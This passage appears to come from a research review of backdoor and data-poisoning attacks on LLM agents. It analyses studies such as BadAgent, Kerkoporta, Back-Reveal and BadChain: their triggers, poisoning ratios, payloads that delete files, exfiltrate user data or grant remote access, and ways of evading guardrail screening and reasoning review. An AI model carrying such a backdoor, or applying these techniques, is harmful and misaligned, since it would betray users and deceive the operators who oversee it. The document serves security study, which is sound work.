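Wang and colleagues report no tests on near misses of the planted phrase, so their results don't show exactly what the model learned. It may react to the exact phrase at the end of a request, to the two words anywhere, or to any chatty remark after the instruction. An ordinary test set of terse task instructions can't distinguish these possibilities. Distinguishing them would require requests with the words in a different position, requests that end in another casual remark such as "you see", and requests that merely contain "know". Yang and colleagues found that "shoes" falsely triggered a backdoor trained on "sneakers",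 which suggests that the looser possibilities are realistic.

If the phrase works anywhere in a request, users can trigger the backdoor by accident. Suppose that staff dictate requests to an agent and say "you know" in one request out of 200. At 600 requests a day and an ASR of 85%, the agent would download the attacker's program two or three times a day without the attacker's involvement. The attacker would gain access to machines at random, and the operator could find the unexplained downloads in the log. If the exact phrase works only at the end of a request and people type their requests, accidents would be rarer, and triggering the backdoor would depend more on knowing the phrase.

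*BadAgent Extension* (Yanes Garrido and Fernandez Arias, 2026) adds two small benchmarks to the original framework, one for robustness across domains and one for how visible the trigger is. Both properties affect whether a planted phrase would still work outside the laboratory, and the first experiment left them largely unmeasured.

### A whole request as the trigger

In December 2023, some months before BadAgent, Dong, Xue and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to download and run a script chosen by the attacker in *The Philosopher's Stone*. They built the backdoor into a trojan adapter, a small add-on file that people download and attach to a language model they already have. Their attacker has no access to the user's input, so the trigger has to be something users will enter on their own. The researchers chose a complete request of the kind found in online tutorials, to download and install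 a popular code editor.

The researchers tested a 33-billion-parameter LLaMA model inside LangChain, a common software framework for agents. Since a real user wouldn't repeat the training request word for word, they had another language model rephrase it in 100 ways. They also collected 100 unrelated commands. This tests the trigger better than BadAgent's experiment did, because it deliberately varies the wording.

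Dong and colleagues compared ordinary data poisoning with a method they call Fusion, which trains a heavily poisoned adapter and then adds its weights to those of a popular harmless one. In the table, the ratio is the number of poisoned examples per clean example. A response counts in the third column if it contains the download instruction with the attacker's address, and in the last column only if the script could run.

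| Method | Ratio | Payload text appeared | Payload could run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary poisoning | 0.1 | 77% | 52% |
| Ordinary poisoning | 0.3 | 70% | 64% |
| Ordinary poisoning | 0.5 | 34% | 30% |
| Fusion | 0.3 | 50% | 28% |
| Fusion | 0.5 | 55% | 23% |
| Fusion | 1.0 | 99% | 86% |

The 86% in their summary is the best result from six configurations. With 100 test requests, its 95% interval is about 78 to 92%. A higher poisoning ratio didn't reliably make the attack more effective. Ordinary poisoning worked less well at the highest ratio, whereas attack success rose steadily in BadAgent with AdaLoRA. The last two columns differ by up to 32 percentage points, so a study that only searches the output for the attacker's address would overstate the danger.

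In a second case, the trigger was a request to send a particular email, and the payload replaced the message with a phishing link. Ordinary poisoning produced the link in 45% and 63% of cases at the two lower ratios. At the highest ratio it failed, and so did Fusion, so a trigger that works for one tool may fail for another in the same agent. Dong and colleagues suspect that the long instructions for the email tool made the association harder to learn.

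None of the 100 unrelated commands produced the payload at any ratio. The test didn't cover closely related commands, such as a request to install a different editor or update the same one, so those might still trigger it. A broad trigger would be less of a problem for the implanter here than in an attack that relies on a secret phrase, because here the implanter wants ordinary users to set it off. A model that also reacted to similar requests would deliver the payload to more users, but the backdoor would be discovered sooner.

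The position of a phrase may also matter. In separate tests with a chat model, where the payload was a misleading link in the answer, Dong and colleagues found that the attack succeeded more often when the trigger and payload both came at the beginning than when both came at the end. They moved the two together, so it's unclear which one made the difference. BadAgent places its phrase at the end of the request and its payload at the first step, a combination this comparison doesn't include.

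### How poisoned records enter a training set

In both experiments, the researchers played the attacker and controlled the training data. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) ask how an attacker would get poisoned records into the data of a developer who isn't cooperating. The attacker could publish poisoned records or a backdoored model, but they also study environment poisoning, which requires access to neither the dataset nor the model.

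To save money, developers commonly train a smaller model on records of a strong "teacher" model using websites and tools, instead of paying people to demonstrate the tasks. In environment poisoning, an attacker who controls some of those websites or tools hides an instruction in them. If the teacher follows the instruction, the record pairs the attacker's text with the attacker's intended action, and the developer trains the smaller model on it.

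Boisvert and colleagues tested the routes on τ-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations in which the agent uses a shop's tools, and on WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of websites. None of the triggers came from the user's request, and every payload sent the user's details or goal to an outside server. For direct poisoning, they added a standard-looking privacy notice to the customer data that a tool returns, or hid a passage about website accessibility in a page.

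The number of poisoned records needed was small, and in the customer-service setting it had a sharp threshold:

| Setting | Poisoned records | Ratio to clean records | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 40 | 1% | 0% |
| Customer service | 80 | 2% | 1.0% |
| Customer service | 100 | 2.5% | 97.1% |
| Websites | 225 | 0.5% | above zero, no figure given |
| Websites | 454 | 1% | 99.1% |

The jump from 1 to 97% took only 20 more records, so the threshold could easily be different with another model, trigger or training run. A safer conclusion is that a dataset can look almost entirely clean and still carry a working backdoor. Only someone who trains the model could plausibly poison 20% or more of the data, as in BadAgent, but an outside contributor could supply 100 of 4,000 records.

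Larger models were no safer in these tests. With 200 poisoned customer-service records, the ASR was 47.0% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 99.7% for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. The smallest model may have learned the association less well. Its backdoor also transferred poorly between domains. When the researchers trained on shop conversations and tested on airline ones, the same number of poisoned records gave an ASR of 1.0% for the 3-billion-parameter model and 82.1% for the 7-billion-parameter one.

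Boisvert and colleagues write that task success in the poisoned models consistently matches that of cleanly trained ones. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the cleanly trained version solved 41.7% of the shop tasks and the version trained with 200 poisoned records solved 35.4%. A gap this large could be due to chance, but these results aren't enough to show that the two perform equally well. Both did better than the untrained model, which solved 22.6%, so a developer who compared the poisoned model only with the untrained one would conclude that the poisoned data had helped.

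To test the case where a backdoored model is published, researchers trained heavily poisoned models further on clean records. The attack success rate (ASR) stayed above 90% in the customer-service setting and at 100% on websites.

For environment poisoning, the teacher's mistakes produced 200 poisoned records among 4,000 in the shop setting. On websites, they produced 1,242 among the 54,000 records left after other models had filtered for quality. Training raised the rate at which agents obeyed the hidden instruction from 17% to 100% in the shop setting and from 41% to 91.7% on websites. The attack is partly an ordinary prompt injection, because the attacker's request is written out in the text.

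Boisvert and colleagues tested whether a developer could screen out the poisoned records with guardrail models, which are classifiers built to flag harmful content. None of the four they ran caught more than 8% of the directly poisoned records. One caught 69.3% of the website records with the hidden instruction and raised no false alarms, but about 380 of those 1,242 records would still get through. The researchers call that more than sufficient, pointing to the 225 records at which the backdoor first appeared. But they report only that the success rate at 225 was above zero. The nearest figure they give is 99.1% at 454 records, and both results come from a different trigger. It is therefore still unclear how well the attack would work after this screening.

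In a side experiment, they replaced the meaningful hidden passage with a random-looking string of configuration codes, about 100 tokens (word fragments) long. With a poisoning ratio of 5%, the ASR was 98.2% for the meaningful text and 8.4% for the random string. At 25%, the random string reached 59.0%, but the agent solved fewer ordinary tasks. A random string is the best secret because nobody will enter it by accident, but on this evidence it can also be the hardest trigger to plant. The string's length may contribute as much to the difficulty as its randomness, so a short invented keyword could behave quite differently.

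### Kerkoporta and current coding agents

Syros and colleagues use such a keyword, a short code that no one would write by chance. Their study is closest to how people use agents in 2026. It covers two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, and three coding harnesses: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and the open-source Pi. The training data contains about 2,400 programming tasks that a much larger model from the same family solved in Claude Code. One payload deletes the working directory, another leaks every command the user later runs, and a third gives the attacker remote access to the machine.

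On unused tasks from the same collection as the training data, the attack success rate (ASR) was between 85.9 and 100%. The researchers also tested five public code repositories that the model had not seen during the poisoning. With a poisoning ratio of 25% of the clean data, the average ASR in these repositories was between 32.7 and 63.4%, depending on the model and payload. With a ratio of 50%, it was between 84.1 and 94.8%. At the lower ratio, results varied widely between repositories. The 4-billion-parameter model ran each of the three payloads in at least 90% of triggered runs in one repository and in none in another.

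This is a reason to distrust high success rates from tests that resemble the training data, as BadAgent's tests do. A backdoor that works reliably in such tests can still fail half the time in an unfamiliar project.

Like BadAgent's records, the poisoned records contain a thought in which the agent acknowledges the trigger before acting on it. When Syros and colleagues removed these thoughts from the training data, the ASR on unfamiliar repositories fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to 0% for the larger one. The larger model still reached 60.9% on familiar tasks, apparently because it had memorised when to act in known surroundings without learning a rule that it could apply elsewhere. The thoughts also expose the attack to anyone who reads the agent's reasoning, because the agent announces the backdoor just before using it. Syros and colleagues point to other work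 that trains models to conceal such thoughts, but they did not combine it with this attack.

Implanting the backdoor made the models worse at ordinary programming. To repair this, Syros and colleagues added a short phase of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, an automatic checker scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores below are average rewards on two sets of programming tasks, as percentages:

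| Model and stage | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, unaltered | 31.0 | 42.9 | – |
| 4B, backdoor implanted | 24.1 | 38.1 | 94.8% |
| 4B, after 12 steps of reinforcement learning | 35.6 | 40.9 | 96.2% |
| 9B, unaltered | 40.9 | 54.3 | – |
| 9B, backdoor implanted | 35.8 | 47.4 | 84.1% |
| 9B, after 22 steps of reinforcement learning | 36.5 | 47.3 | 83.8% |

The repaired 4-billion-parameter model beats the original on one benchmark and nearly matches it on the other. The 9-billion-parameter model stays below the original on both. Much of its deficit comes from attempts that timed out, and when these are excluded it beats the original on TerminalBench-Lite. Syros and colleagues conclude that users could have a direct incentive to adopt a backdoored model. This is plausible for the smaller model, but the comparison favours the attack because the original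 didn't receive the extra reinforcement learning. A competitor who gave the original the same training without the backdoor might offer a better model.

The repaired 4-billion-parameter model had a success rate of 96.2%, compared with 94.8% before the repair. The difference is too small to suggest that the repair strengthened the backdoor. The rate excludes runs in which the agent never encountered the trigger. Before the repair, the agent encountered the trigger in 90 of 100 runs and carried out the payload in 85. The 85% rate over all runs is more relevant to an attacker who depends on the agent opening the right file.

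The ASR also depended on the harness. For models trained on records from Claude Code, the ASR in that harness was 97.0% for the smaller model and 91.0% for the larger. In Pi, which has a similar tool for running commands, the rates were 74.0% and 77.0%. In Codex CLI, which expects commands in another format, they fell to 37.3% and 63.0%. Syros and colleagues also trained versions to respond to the keyword only if the harness offers a certain tool found in Claude Code. With the tool present, the ASR was 62.8% for the smaller model and 95.0% for the larger. Without it, both rates were zero, so testing the correct phrase in a harness that lacks the tool would not reveal the backdoor.

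### What the attacker controls after publication

Syros and colleagues assume that the attacker has no control over the model once it is public. Other people run it, and they choose the harness and the task. The backdoor therefore stays inactive until the trigger appears in the victim's context.

An invented keyword won't appear unless someone plants it. In the experiments, the researchers put it into filenames and files that the agent would read while doing a harmless task. A real attacker would have to do something similar, for instance in a public repository. This design therefore assumes an attacker who no longer controls the model but can still write to places it reads from. The attacker makes up for not knowing the victim by choosing the trigger's location in advance.

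An attacker can't leave a phrase that a user must type somewhere for agents to come across. If the phrase is secret, the attacker needs access to an agent that runs the altered model, and publishing the model doesn't guarantee that access. The attacker could try the phrase on many public agents and see whether any of them contacts the attacker's server. This would find reachable victims, but it would also leave the same odd request in many companies' logs.

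Dong and colleagues offer two ways around the problem. The implanter can choose a request that many people will make anyway, as with the code editor, or recommend a particular phrase in the published description of the model. Users often copy suggested prompts from such descriptions, and a claim that the phrase improves the answers would give them a reason to type it. A phrase that nobody would otherwise enter would then become common among people who run the altered model. The researchers mention this idea in their threat model but don't measure how many users would follow the advice.

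Other people's changes may also affect a backdoor after it is published. For example, someone may attach a trojan adapter to a model that differs from the one the attacker trained it on. Dong and colleagues tested this with chat models, using misleading links as the payload. Adapters made by ordinary poisoning produced the link in 0 to 92% of triggered cases, depending on the model and the trigger's position. Adapters made by Fusion produced it in 80 to 100%. The attacker can prepare for some changes, but can't test the backdoor on combinations that don't exist yet.

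In Kerkoporta, Syros and colleagues say the trigger can appear anywhere in the agent's context, but they place it only in tool results, so they do not test phrases in the user's request. Their records begin with one human message, and the later messages come from tools. They explicitly exclude later turns in which a person corrects or redirects the agent. People often do this in everyday coding sessions, and a trigger phrase in the fifth message would reach an agent that had already read the project's files and perhaps received permission to run commands.

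A current model could very likely learn a trigger in the request, since much weaker models did so in BadAgent. But the 96.2% figure isn't an estimate of how well such a trigger would work, because the training pairs teach the model to react to the keyword in a tool result. Changing only the format of commands reduced the success rate from 97.0% to 37.3%, and moving the trigger into a person's message could reduce it similarly unless the attacker trained for it. To find out, researchers would have to poison records with the phrase in the first request or a later one, then test the model in unfamiliar projects with both the phrase and others that only resemble it.

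## Training experiments in which ordinary words are the trigger

In the shopping experiments by Yang and colleagues, the trigger is the word "sneakers", which anyone who wants a pair will type. They call this version the Query-Attack because the trigger is in the user's query. When the trigger appears, the backdoored agent buys from one brand, Adidas.

### One request for sneakers

Yang and colleagues illustrate the attack with a request for size 10 black sneakers under $170. A normal agent searches Amazon for the size, colour and price limit. The results include a Puma pair at $120 to $160 and an Adidas pair at $160 to $250, and the agent buys the Puma pair. The backdoored agent decides in its first thought to look for Adidas, and adds the brand name to an otherwise identical search. Its results are all Adidas, so it buys an Adidas pair.

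The added word limits the list to a single brand, so the agent can pick the best match from it, as a normal agent would, and still do what the attacker wants. Anyone who read only the later steps would see an agent comparing sizes and prices.

To make the poisoned training records, the researchers gave GPT-4 requests for sneakers and told it to favour the attacker's brand while it shopped. They then checked by hand that the records carried out the attack, and apparently kept only those in which the purchase matched the request reasonably well. An agent trained on these records therefore learns to buy the attacker's brand while still meeting the user's request reasonably well.

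### The step at which the behaviour departs from normal

A normal record for a request $q$ is a sequence of steps $ta_1, \dots, ta_N$, where each $ta_i$ is a thought and an action. In a poisoned record, the request $\hat q$ contains the trigger. The first $j$ steps stay normal, and the attacker changes the rest, which carry a hat. With $h_i$ for everything that happened before step $i$, the training objective simplifies to

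$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\;\prod_{i=1}^{j}\pi_\theta(ta_i \mid \hat q, h_i)\;\prod_{i=j+1}^{N}\pi_\theta(\widehat{ta}_i \mid \hat q, h_i)\right]$$

The expectation is over the poisoned records. The first product is the probability of the normal steps, and the second is the probability of the attacker's steps. They multiply because the agent reproduces the record only if it gets every step right. In practice, fine-tuning uses the logarithm of this expression, which turns the products into a sum with one term per step. The clean records in the mixture contribute similar terms without hats.

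In the shopping attack, $j = 0$. The first product is empty, and the agent departs from normal in its first thought.

Yang and colleagues imagine an agent that deletes a whole directory instead of one file. In this example, $j > 0$, and the training rewards normal behaviour for several steps after the trigger appears. The model has to learn to misbehave only when the request contains the trigger word and the task has reached a certain point.

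If the payload is delayed, a person who approves only the agent's plan or its first command would see nothing wrong. But a delay also gives the run more chances to go another way before it reaches the payload, for instance because a command fails. How much this matters is unknown, because the researchers tested their Query-Attack only on shopping, where the agent's behavior departed from normal at the first step.

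### From 5 to 50 poisoned records

Yang and colleagues started with LLaMA2-7B-Chat, an open-weight model from 2023 with 7 billion parameters, and trained it on AgentInstruct, which BadAgent also used. AgentInstruct has 1,866 records of six kinds of task, including 351 shopping records from WebShop, a simulated online shop. They added between 5 and 50 poisoned records and tested each resulting agent on 100 new requests for sneakers. They counted a run as a success if the agent's thoughts and actions showed the planted behaviour.

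The last column of the table belongs to a second attack, in which the trigger is in the search results.

| Poisoned records | Share of shopping data | Share of all data | ASR, trigger in request | Reward on sneaker requests | ASR, trigger in search results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (50 clean ones added) | – | – | 0% | 61.78 | 7% |
| 5 | 1.4% | 0.3% | 37% | 49.72 | 17% |
| 10 | 2.8% | 0.5% | 51% | 64.15 | 48% |
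| 20 | 5.4% | 1.1% | 73% | 56.85 | 49% |
| 30 | 7.9% | 1.6% | 83% | 46.63 | 50% |
| 40 | 10.2% | 2.1% | 100% | 56.46 | 78% |
| 50 | 12.5% | 2.6% | 100% | 48.33 | 78% |

With 100 successes in 100 requests, the true attack success rate is very likely above 96%. The clean agent's rate was 0%, so the poisoning accounts for all of the attack's success. A clean agent has little reason to add a brand name to a search when the user never mentioned that brand.

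The researchers call the second column the relative poisoning ratio and the third the absolute ratio. Both count the poisoned records in the denominator, so 50 records make up 50/401 of the shopping data and 50/1,916 of all the data. The relative ratio shows how much clean shopping data there is to counteract the poison. The absolute ratio determines how many poisoned records an inspector would find by sampling the whole dataset at random, which is two or three per 100 on average.

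In a further experiment, the researchers mixed in about 3,800 ordinary chat conversations, which cut the absolute ratio from 2.6 to 0.9% but left the relative ratio at 12.5%. The ASR for the request trigger was 99%, so diluting the poison with unrelated data gave almost no protection against it. The relative ratio and the number of poisoned records both stayed the same, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. For the trigger in the search results, the ASR fell from 78 to 64%, so the researchers' conclusion that extra data "barely" affects the attack fits only the request trigger well.

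### What the favoured brand costs the user

The reward measures how well the purchase fits the request. It is lower for most of the poisoned agents than for the clean one, but it doesn't fall steadily as the attack gets stronger. The agent trained with 10 poisoned records showed the planted behaviour in 51% of runs and still scored higher than the clean agent. The agents with 40 and 50 poisoned records both had an attack success rate of 100%, but their rewards differ by 8 points. Rewards probably vary by about that much between training runs, and the researchers report only one result per row. The last two rows average 52.4, about 9 points below the clean agent, which is a fair but rough estimate of how much the attack lowers the reward.

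Yang and colleagues blame both the smaller choice within a single brand and runs in which the agent finds no suitable Adidas pair and clicks back and forth until it runs out of steps. The second explanation doesn't fit the strongest attack well, because the agent in that attack completed more of its tasks than the clean agent did.

The poisoning had few clear effects on other requests. On shopping requests without the trigger, the agent with 50 poisoned records in its training data scored 60.75 and the clean agent scored 61.74. On operating-system tasks, the poisoned agent solved 11.81%, between the 11.11% and 15.65% that two clean agents solved. The researchers do see some harm to other tasks at the higher poisoning ratios, and suggest that changing the agent's first thought on one kind of request affects how it starts on others. A developer would have trouble telling that harm from chance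 using these scores.

The version with added chat data is an exception. Its reward on ordinary shopping requests was 44.33, compared with 53.37 for a clean agent trained on the same chat data. A developer who had the clean agent for comparison might well notice the difference.

### Shoes, shirts and boots

A purchase of Adidas shoes is weak evidence of a backdoor unless the agent behaves differently on other requests. On 200 shopping requests without the word "sneakers", the agents that Yang and colleagues trained with 5 to 40 poisoned records each chose Adidas twice, the agent trained with 50 chose it once, and the clean agents never did. Increasing the number of poisoned records beyond 5 didn't make these choices more frequent, so the stronger attacks were no less selective on this test.

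The researchers suggest that requests for "shoes" caused these false triggers because the model represents the two words by similar internal vectors. They don't state how many of the 200 requests concerned shoes, so it's unclear how precise the trigger is. It is quite precise if there were 100 such requests, but if there were only four, the agent went wrong on up to half of the requests closest to the trigger.

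The researchers also deliberately widened the trigger to a set of product words that includes shirts, boots, shoes and clothing. With 50 poisoned records, the ASR was 68%, compared with 100% for sneakers alone. They attribute the drop to conflict with the clean training data, in which the agent buys other brands when people ask for shirts or boots. The ASR may also have dropped because the same 50 records covered more words. If they were divided equally among five words, each word would have 10 records, and 10 records for sneakers alone gave an ASR of 51%.

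A trigger with a lower ASR can still lead to more purchases if it matches more requests. Suppose that 0.2% of a shop's requests mention sneakers and 1% mention any product in the wider set. Out of 100,000 requests, the sneaker trigger would steer all 200 that match it, and the wider trigger would steer 680 of the 1,000 that match it. An attacker who earns a commission might well prefer the wider trigger despite the higher risk of discovery. The check on untriggered requests covers only the sneaker trigger, so it is unknown how far the wider trigger's effect spreads to products outside its list.

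Researchers can test whether a model has learned a general rule or memorised particular words by using variants of the trigger that were absent from training. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) does this for backdoors planted before any fine-tuning. One kind of trigger in the study is a rare string, and the other is an ordinary type of file path that users mention when they ask an agent to set something up. The tests use paths that the model never saw in training. One of the study's two success measures is Pass@32. By the usual convention, it counts a success if any of 32 attempts produces the payload, so an agent that does so only 5% of the time would score about 81%.

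### The same payload with the trigger in the search results

In the second shopping attack, the Observation-Attack, the agent searches normally. If Adidas sneakers appear among the results, it buys them and ignores better offers. In the example with the $170 limit, the Puma pair appears in the results, but the agent passes over it.

With 50 poisoned records, the Observation-Attack had an attack success rate of 78%, against 100% when the trigger was in the request. Yang and colleagues conclude that a trigger hidden in an observation is harder for a model to detect and act on. They also found that the Observation-Attack harmed performance on other tasks less, which they attribute to the agent's first thought staying normal.

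Several other differences could contribute to the 22-point gap. Adding a word to a search is a simpler payload than picking one brand from a mixed list. The test requests also differ. For the Observation-Attack, the researchers used only requests for which a normal search returns Adidas sneakers, because otherwise the trigger would never appear. They write that they also chose requests on which clean agents would not select the brand, yet the two clean agents still did what the attacker wanted in 7% and 9% of cases. Subtracting those rates leaves roughly 70 percentage points attributable to the poisoning.

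In BadAgent, by contrast, triggers in the environment worked better than the phrase in the request. A planted button or an absurdly priced product stands out more than a familiar brand in a list of shoes, so how much a trigger stands out may matter more than whether it comes from the user or the environment.

The request also plays a part in the Observation-Attack, because every poisoned record starts from a request for sneakers. The agent may have learned to react to the brand only when the user wants sneakers. This could be tested by asking the agent for shirts and including Adidas shirts in the results.

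### A correct answer by a chosen route

The third attack, called the Thought-Attack, changes the steps the agent takes but not its final answer. In the shopping example, the agent searches eBay instead of Amazon and buys the same Puma pair. Yang and colleagues tested the attack on translation. They wanted the agent to call one particular translation service, out of three that could do the job, whenever a user asked for a translation.

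Although they treat this attack separately from the Query-Attack, the request activates it as well. No special word is necessary, because the trigger is the task. The objective changes accordingly:

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\left[\;\prod_{i=1}^{N-1}\pi_\theta(\widehat{ta}_i \mid q, h_i)\;\cdot\;\pi_\theta(ta_N \mid q, h_N)\right]$$

The steps up to $N-1$ follow the attacker's route, and the last step, the answer, is the normal one.

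The researchers trained LLaMA2-7B on about 4,000 records from ToolBench, a large collection of tool-use examples. Of these records, 80 were translation tasks, and the researchers varied the share of those 80 that used the target translation service. They measured the attack's success by how often the agent used only that service and by how often it called the service at least once. The second measure suits eavesdropping, because a single call hands over the text. Poisoned agents became more likely to call the target service and completed about as many tasks as before.

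At a stated poisoning ratio of 25%, 20 records use the target service and 30 use each of the other two, so the target service appears less often than it would in an even split (33%). The agent labelled clean had no training examples of the target service, so some of the increase comes from teaching the agent to use the service. A comparison with an agent trained on an even split would isolate the effect of the attack better.

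The researchers took all 80 records from the existing collection. Each accurately shows an agent using a genuine service. The poisoning comes entirely from the records' proportions, so someone who reads them one by one will find nothing to remove.

### What the user could notice

After a Query-Attack, the user receives an order for sneakers that roughly fit the request. If the agent's interface displays its searches, the user could spot a brand name that they never typed. The agent never retrieved the better offer from another brand, so the user would have to repeat the search by hand or with a different agent to find it. After an Observation-Attack, the better offer is in the record of the run, and a careful reader could ask why the agent ignored it.

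A user of the translating agent has less evidence of a backdoor. The translation is correct, so comparing it with another agent's output doesn't expose the problem. If the user can open the list of tool calls, they will see the name of a real translation service. Even a hundred calls in a row to the same service would prove little, since a normal agent may also consistently choose one service. If the service harms the user by keeping a copy of a confidential letter, it does so on a server that neither the user nor the operator can inspect.

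### Topics that make an agent leak stored data

Back-Reveal, an attack that Zhang and Pei published in July 2026, combines an everyday trigger with a payload much worse than an unwanted brand mention. The agent gives the user a useful answer, but it also sends stored details about the user, such as name, location and email address, to the attacker's server. It first retrieves the details by calling its memory tool, as a helpful assistant might. Then it makes two calls at once, an ordinary web search and a request to the attacker's server that looks like another search but carries the details in encoded form.

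Zhang and Pei imagine an attacker who publishes a model as a specialist assistant for livestreamers, for people caring for someone with Alzheimer's disease, or for students of artificial intelligence. The triggers are terms from the same field. One is "donepezil", a dementia drug, and another is "memory" together with "care". A trigger can have up to five words, which may appear anywhere in the question. Advertising the model for a particular field attracts people who will use these terms, so the attacker doesn't need to wait for a random user to mention a dementia drug.

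They trained three open-weight models: Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-Nemo (12 billion parameters) and gpt-oss-20b. For each field they generated 125,000 poisoned examples, 2,500 for each of 50 triggers, and added clean ones. Yang and colleagues needed 50 poisoned examples. Using 125,000 is realistic only for an attacker who trains the model.

They tested each combination of model, field and trigger length on 1,000 questions with the trigger, and measured false triggers on 5,000 general questions. The ranges cover all models and fields:

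| Words in the trigger | ASR | False-trigger rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3–96.6% | 0.8–1.2% |
| 2 | 95.8–97.4% | 0.2–0.3% |
| 3 | 96.7–98.1% | 0.1–0.2% |
| 4 | 97.2–98.6% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 97.9–98.8% | 0.1% |

Longer triggers score better in both columns, but fewer users' requests contain them. Suppose that 20% of a livestreaming assistant's users mention one product and half of those also mention a second. The one-word trigger would leak data in about 19% of conversations and the two-word trigger in under 10%, even though the two-word trigger has a slightly higher attack success rate.

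It's also unclear what the comparison of trigger lengths measures. In the published procedure, triggers of all lengths in one field go into a single training set. A model trained that way to react to one product's name would react to a question naming that product and a second one because of the first product's name alone. The separate false-trigger rates make sense only if each length had its own model.

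The general questions come from Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions, few of which are likely to concern livestreaming or dementia care. Testing on them can show that the agent doesn't leak data when someone asks for a recipe. A carer who asks about sleep problems without naming a drug is a harder case. The shoe purchases in the earlier experiment came from requests that were similarly close to the trigger.

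A run counts as a success if the agent writes the memory call and then a request to the attacker's server, even if the encoded details are wrong. The runs took place in a sandbox with invented users, and a real harness might block the request. The attack success rate is therefore better evidence that the models learned when to act than that the theft would succeed.

### Keeping the leak open over several turns

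After the first leak, the attacker's server sends back text that looks like a search result. It contains useful facts, a hint about information the attacker still wants, and more trigger words. If the user asked about streaming problems, the server's reply might mention that connection quality varies by provider and region. The agent passes on the advice and asks the user which provider they have. Because the agent's own answer now contains trigger words, its next turn can activate the backdoor even if the user's reply has none.

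The user supplies the trigger once, by accident. After that, the attacker supplies it through the agent's own words, so an investigator who searches only the user's messages would find just one trigger for several leaks.

Zhang and Pei used a model of the conversation to estimate how many personal details an attacker would collect over several turns. They multiplied the average attack success rate for two- and three-word triggers, 97.0%, by the share of the server's replies that got past the filters in front of the agent, 81 to 87%. This gives a chance of about 79 to 84% that one turn succeeds. Each successful turn yields up to two of ten personal details. They report that an attacker would have about 7.8 details after five turns if the user cooperates fully, and 2.6 if each turn has a 50% chance of the conversation continuing in the attacker's favour.

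Their printed formula doesn't give these totals. For $T$ turns it is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{details}] \approx \min\Big(2\sum_{t=1}^{T} p^{\,t},\; 10\Big)$$

The power $p^t$ means the attack ends at the first failed turn. With $p$ between 0.79 and 0.84, the printed formula gives 5.2 to 6.1 details over five turns. If each turn instead succeeds or fails independently, the expected number is $2Tp$, or about 7.9 for $p = 0.79$, which is close to the reported figure. For the less cooperative user, the printed formula gives about 1.3 to 1.4 details.

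Both versions also assume that the 97.0% holds for turns in which only the agent's previous answer contains the trigger. This is untested, because the figure comes from questions in which the user's message contained it. Zhang and Pei call their figures an upper bound. Several turns can plausibly yield more than a single turn, because users reveal new facts as they talk, but nobody has yet measured how much more.

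### Where commercial bias ends and a backdoor begins

A backdoor can also make a model recommend a brand, which is less clearly an attack than stealing a carer's contact details. In *AutoBackdoor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained chat models without tools to recommend McDonald's when a question contains the phrase "fast food". A language-model agent wrote the poisoned examples, which the researchers mixed with 1,000 clean ones. With 10 poisoned examples, the attack success rate on three small open-weight models was between 31% and 61%. With 200, it was between 94% and 96%, and GPT-4o reached 99.85% after training through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

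An unaltered model is also likely to answer a question about fast food with McDonald's, but the main results include no such model for comparison. On the Llama model, five ways of building the trigger all gave an attack success rate between 52 and 61% with 10 poisoned examples, possibly because the model already named the chain about half the time. If so, much of the 96% would reflect ordinary preference.

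Almost any topic-dependent preference would fit Matsuoka's definition of a backdoor as a policy with two branches, if "the request is about sneakers" counts as the trigger condition. A model may favour a brand because the reviews in its training data praised it. A shop may tell its agent to promote the house brand, and a manufacturer may pay to have its own brand promoted, as it pays for keyword advertisements. On this reading, the Query-Attack is hidden advertising, and calling it a backdoor makes a commercial practice sound like an attack. Yang and colleagues themselves suggest that methods like the Thought-Attack could be used to build personalised agents that act as their users prefer.

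This can be called a backdoor partly because the behaviour is so narrow. The agent trained with 50 poisoned records chose Adidas on all 100 sneaker requests but on only one of 200 others. A general preference for Adidas would presumably also appear in requests for shoes and shirts. The attacker chose the trigger word so that an operator who tested the agent on other products would approve it without seeing how it responds to users who ask for sneakers.

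Narrowness alone doesn't show whether an attacker planted a preference. A paid placement may also cover only sneakers, and an attacker may plant a broad preference with no clear boundary. In the translation experiment, an attacker could assemble 80 records that all use one service, but so could a developer who happened to have no others. Identical training on the same records would produce the same model, so no test of its behaviour could show which of them had assembled the records.

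For payloads of this kind, the distinction between a bias and a backdoor has to depend on authorisation. A preference is a bias if the operator chose it or knowingly accepted it, even if hiding it from users is dishonest, and a backdoor if someone else planted it without the operator's knowledge. Determining which one an agent has requires records of where its training data came from and who approved it.

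## Experiments that plant the rule in prompts or memory and leave the model unaltered

An attacker can also plant a rule without changing the model's weights. Language models pick up patterns from examples in their input, an ability called in-context learning. If a prompt contains a few questions with worked answers, the model tends to answer the next question the same way. An attacker who controls some of those examples can make them follow a conditional rule, and the model may then follow it too.

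Planting the rule in a prompt or memory lets attackers target closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude. Outsiders can't download these models, but they can send them poisoned examples the same way they send any other text. Wang and colleagues needed open-weight models because they backdoored them by retraining. Some companies sell fine-tuning, which is how Li and colleagues backdoored GPT-4o, but the company runs that training and can inspect the data. However, a rule planted in text disappears when someone deletes the text, and it affects only agents that read that text.

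### A rule shown by worked examples

BadChain, from January 2024, set the pattern for much of the later work. Xiang and colleagues start with a prompt that contains several worked examples, each with a question, a chain of reasoning steps and an answer. They alter some of the examples in three ways:

1. They add the trigger to the question.
2. They insert an extra reasoning step after the correct ones, such as multiplying the result by a fixed number.
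3. They change the answer to match.

The attacker writes examples that contain a trigger, a wrong answer and a step connecting the two, then adds the same trigger to the question they want the model to get wrong. Without the connecting step, the attack worked in at most 18.3% of cases. With it, the average attack success rate was 76.6% for Llama 2, 85.1% for GPT-3.5, 87.1% for PaLM 2 and 97.0% for GPT-4.

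These results show that a capable model can learn a conditional rule from its prompt alone. However, the models tested have long been superseded, and the six test sets contain maths problems, common-sense questions and letter puzzles and involve no tools.

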